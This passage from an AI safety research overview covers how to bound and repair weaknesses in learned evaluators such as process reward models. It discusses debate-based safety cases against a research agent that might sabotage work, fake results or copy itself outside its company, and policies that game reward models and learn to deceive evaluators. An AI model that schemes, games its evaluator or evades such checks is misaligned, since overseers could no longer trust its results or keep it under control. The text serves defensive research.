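An extra condition restores a bound. Suppose every possible attack is within distance $d$ of one that the tester has checked, and severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every checked attack has a severity of at most $\eta$, no attack can exceed

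$$\eta + Ld$$

With $\eta = 0.02$, $L = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the limit is 0.07. The tester has to know $L$ and needs a distance measure that covers both the problem and the edit.

Both are hard to get for text, where adding one word can make a large difference, as GPT-4o's verdicts on "Solution" and "The solution" showed. Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on a real process reward model, setting $L$ to 0.46, the largest rate of change they had seen. The limit stayed at 0.48 until their test included all 25 types, then fell to 0.02. The worst attack they had found gained only 0.294, so the limit was useless until coverage was complete. They present these numbers only as an illustration, because the true $L$ may be higher and the 25 types do not cover every possible edit.

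### Before and after repairing a process reward model

The researchers also repaired the process reward model on which they had found 44 successful edits. In the most careful test, they searched 53 problems, found 20 successful edits and fine-tuned the model to score these below the correct originals. They added a training term meant to keep the scores of ordinary solutions steady. They did this three times and ran two new searches against each repaired model on 54 other problems.

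| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a successful edit | 8 of 54 (14.8%) | 2 to 4 of 54 (3.7% to 7.4%) |
| Average gain per problem | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
| Ranking of correct above corrupted solutions (AUROC) | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 |
| Error in scores read as probabilities (Brier score) | 0.342 | 0.365 to 0.385 |

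The average gain fell by 57–72%, but the largest gain fell by only 36–47%. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate how much the repair helped in the worst case. The repaired models also ranked solutions better but scored them less accurately, because they gave both good and bad solutions scores that were too high.

An earlier repair had looked almost complete. After it, new searches found one successful edit, with a gain of only 0.0012, instead of 44. On a set of harder problems, the number fell from 41 to zero. That repair only lowered the scores of edits that had already been found, without the term meant to keep ordinary scores steady, which may explain part of the difference. The earlier comparison on the easier problems also did not use matched problems before and after the repair.

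The variety of the training examples seems to have mattered little. Repairs based on random edits did at least as well as repairs based on the sorted collection, leaving 2 of 54 problems with a successful edit. Further training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. All 20 edits used in the careful repair added confident checking steps around a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show whether the repaired model can resist other kinds of attack.

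### When single errors are cheap

A small error rate may be enough for safety if each error does little damage and developers correct the system before the damage adds up. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

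The developers train the agent through debate and would have to establish four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$ while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

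The fourth claim depends on how much harm one decision can do. Let $v$ be the largest loss from a single decision, $k$ the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The total loss is then at most on the order of

$$vk\sqrt{T} + v\varepsilon T$$

The first part is the loss incurred during learning, and the second comes from the errors that remain. An error rate of 0.1% over a million decisions leaves 1,000 errors. A large company could probably tolerate them if each wastes at most an hour of a researcher's time. But no company should tolerate that error rate if a single error could let the agent copy itself to computers outside the company.

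Buhl and colleagues try to keep $v$ small by restricting the setting in which the agent works. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Another version of the model checks the paper in several debates, and people use the paper only if it passes all of them. The developers then reset the datacentre.

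The argument assumes that every remaining error is the worst one possible, because a scheming agent could save its bad actions for cases where the human judges would miss them. The next step is meant to show that sabotage needs more bad actions than the error rate allows.

Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. An error rate of 0.1% gives an average of 10 bad actions per run, and if errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million. But if 0.1% is only an average over 100 runs, the agent could behave perfectly in 99 of them and commit all 1,000 bad actions in the other, so the limit must hold within each run. Bad actions also must not build up across runs, and Buhl and colleagues warn that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

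They don't believe developers can make this argument convincingly with current methods. Nobody yet knows how to rule out that an agent avoided trying certain strategies in training. It is also unclear how often human judges make systematic mistakes, which will not average out during training as random ones should.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving's proposal deals with systematic errors by assuming that an opponent controls them. One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set containing at most an $\varepsilon$-fraction of questions under the chosen distribution. Whenever one of these questions comes up, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

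If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice would win exactly when some argument for the statement survives every set of errors that Bob could choose. If Alice's case depends on the human's answer to a single question, Bob can overrule that answer and win, even if the human was right. Alice would need enough other lines of argument that Bob's allowance can't cover them all.

The rule protects against errors whose locations are unknown, but it can also defeat true statements. As Wei Dai's objection implies, Bob can overrule every question relevant to a dispute if together they make up less than an $\varepsilon$-fraction of the distribution.

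Bob also can't list every question to overrule, because there are far too many. Irving suggests keeping a frozen copy of Bob and asking it, for each question, whether to overrule the human. Resetting the copy each time keeps its answers consistent, and testing it on random questions shows whether it overrules too often. However, the copy would need a good strategy for the whole debate before the debate starts, which could be very hard.

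To use such a rule with a learned evaluator, a developer would need an upper bound on its errors. A search for gameable inputs gives only a lower bound, so a measured share of 1% would not justify setting $\varepsilon$ to 1%.

### Whether an evaluator has to be right only about the current policy

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a March 2023 post by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that weak evaluators threaten most plans for aligning AI. It distinguishes the main system from helper systems, such as reward models, that train or check it. It rates the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and for debate. It rates the risk as lower for training a model to imitate people, because the main system then has little incentive to exploit anything.

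Critics of this argument say that a reward model can be vulnerable to some attacks as long as it is right, on average, about the responses the current policy writes. If the policy starts to exploit a flaw, the bad responses appear among those that people label. The developer retrains the reward model on these labels, and the exploit no longer earns a high reward. New flaws may appear, but the same process can correct them. On this view, poor robustness mainly raises the number of human labels needed, and larger models have tended to need fewer labels to learn a task. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy also gives people more time to react.

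The dispute is therefore largely about how many human labels the evaluator needs. In the earlier example of a policy that writes a lone "{" in 4% of its responses, exploitation would start at about step 41, after some 10,500 responses. If people had labelled 1% of those responses, they would have seen at least four examples of "{". That might be enough if the evaluator learns from them that a symbol is not an answer, but not if it needs hundreds of examples and then has to learn "[" separately.

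Existing experiments partly support each side. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit with a rule, the policy soon found another, which suggests that narrow corrections delay gaming only briefly. But Bukharin and colleagues needed only two rounds of retraining to stop their attack. Frequent updates seem most promising when each one trains the evaluator to reject a whole class of bad responses.

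Defenders of the original worry also doubt that human labeling can keep up as models improve. A little reinforcement learning may bring out abilities a model already has, but teaching it to outperform every human may take far more steps. Collecting fresh labels would then be too slow and expensive, so the policy would spend most of its training against an outdated evaluator.

They also worry that a policy rewarded for cheating before the reward is corrected might develop a tendency to deceive the evaluator, and that later training might hide this tendency instead of removing it. The coding models that Beigi and colleagues trained quickly went back to cheating when the flawed reward returned, which is weak evidence for this. The critics reply that fooling a reward model mostly produces worse answers, which developers will notice early and have commercial reasons to fix.

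A developer can reduce this risk by discarding the policy that learned to exploit the reward model. The developer trains a policy against the current reward model, has people label its responses, and retrains the reward model on those labels. The developer then resets the policy to its last checkpoint and trains it again with the improved reward model. This repeats until the labelers approve of the results, so the final policy has received little reward for the exploits they found. The process takes more computation and more labels, and the extra amount needed would be a useful measure of how much the evaluator's weakness matters.

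Updates come too late when the first bad response does the damage. An evaluator that screens an agent's actions before they happen has to catch every disastrous one, no matter how rarely the current policy attempts it. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such settings. They suggest having the agent propose many candidate actions and applying the debate checks to those first. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about the most serious actions. They are "far from confident" that either idea will be enough.
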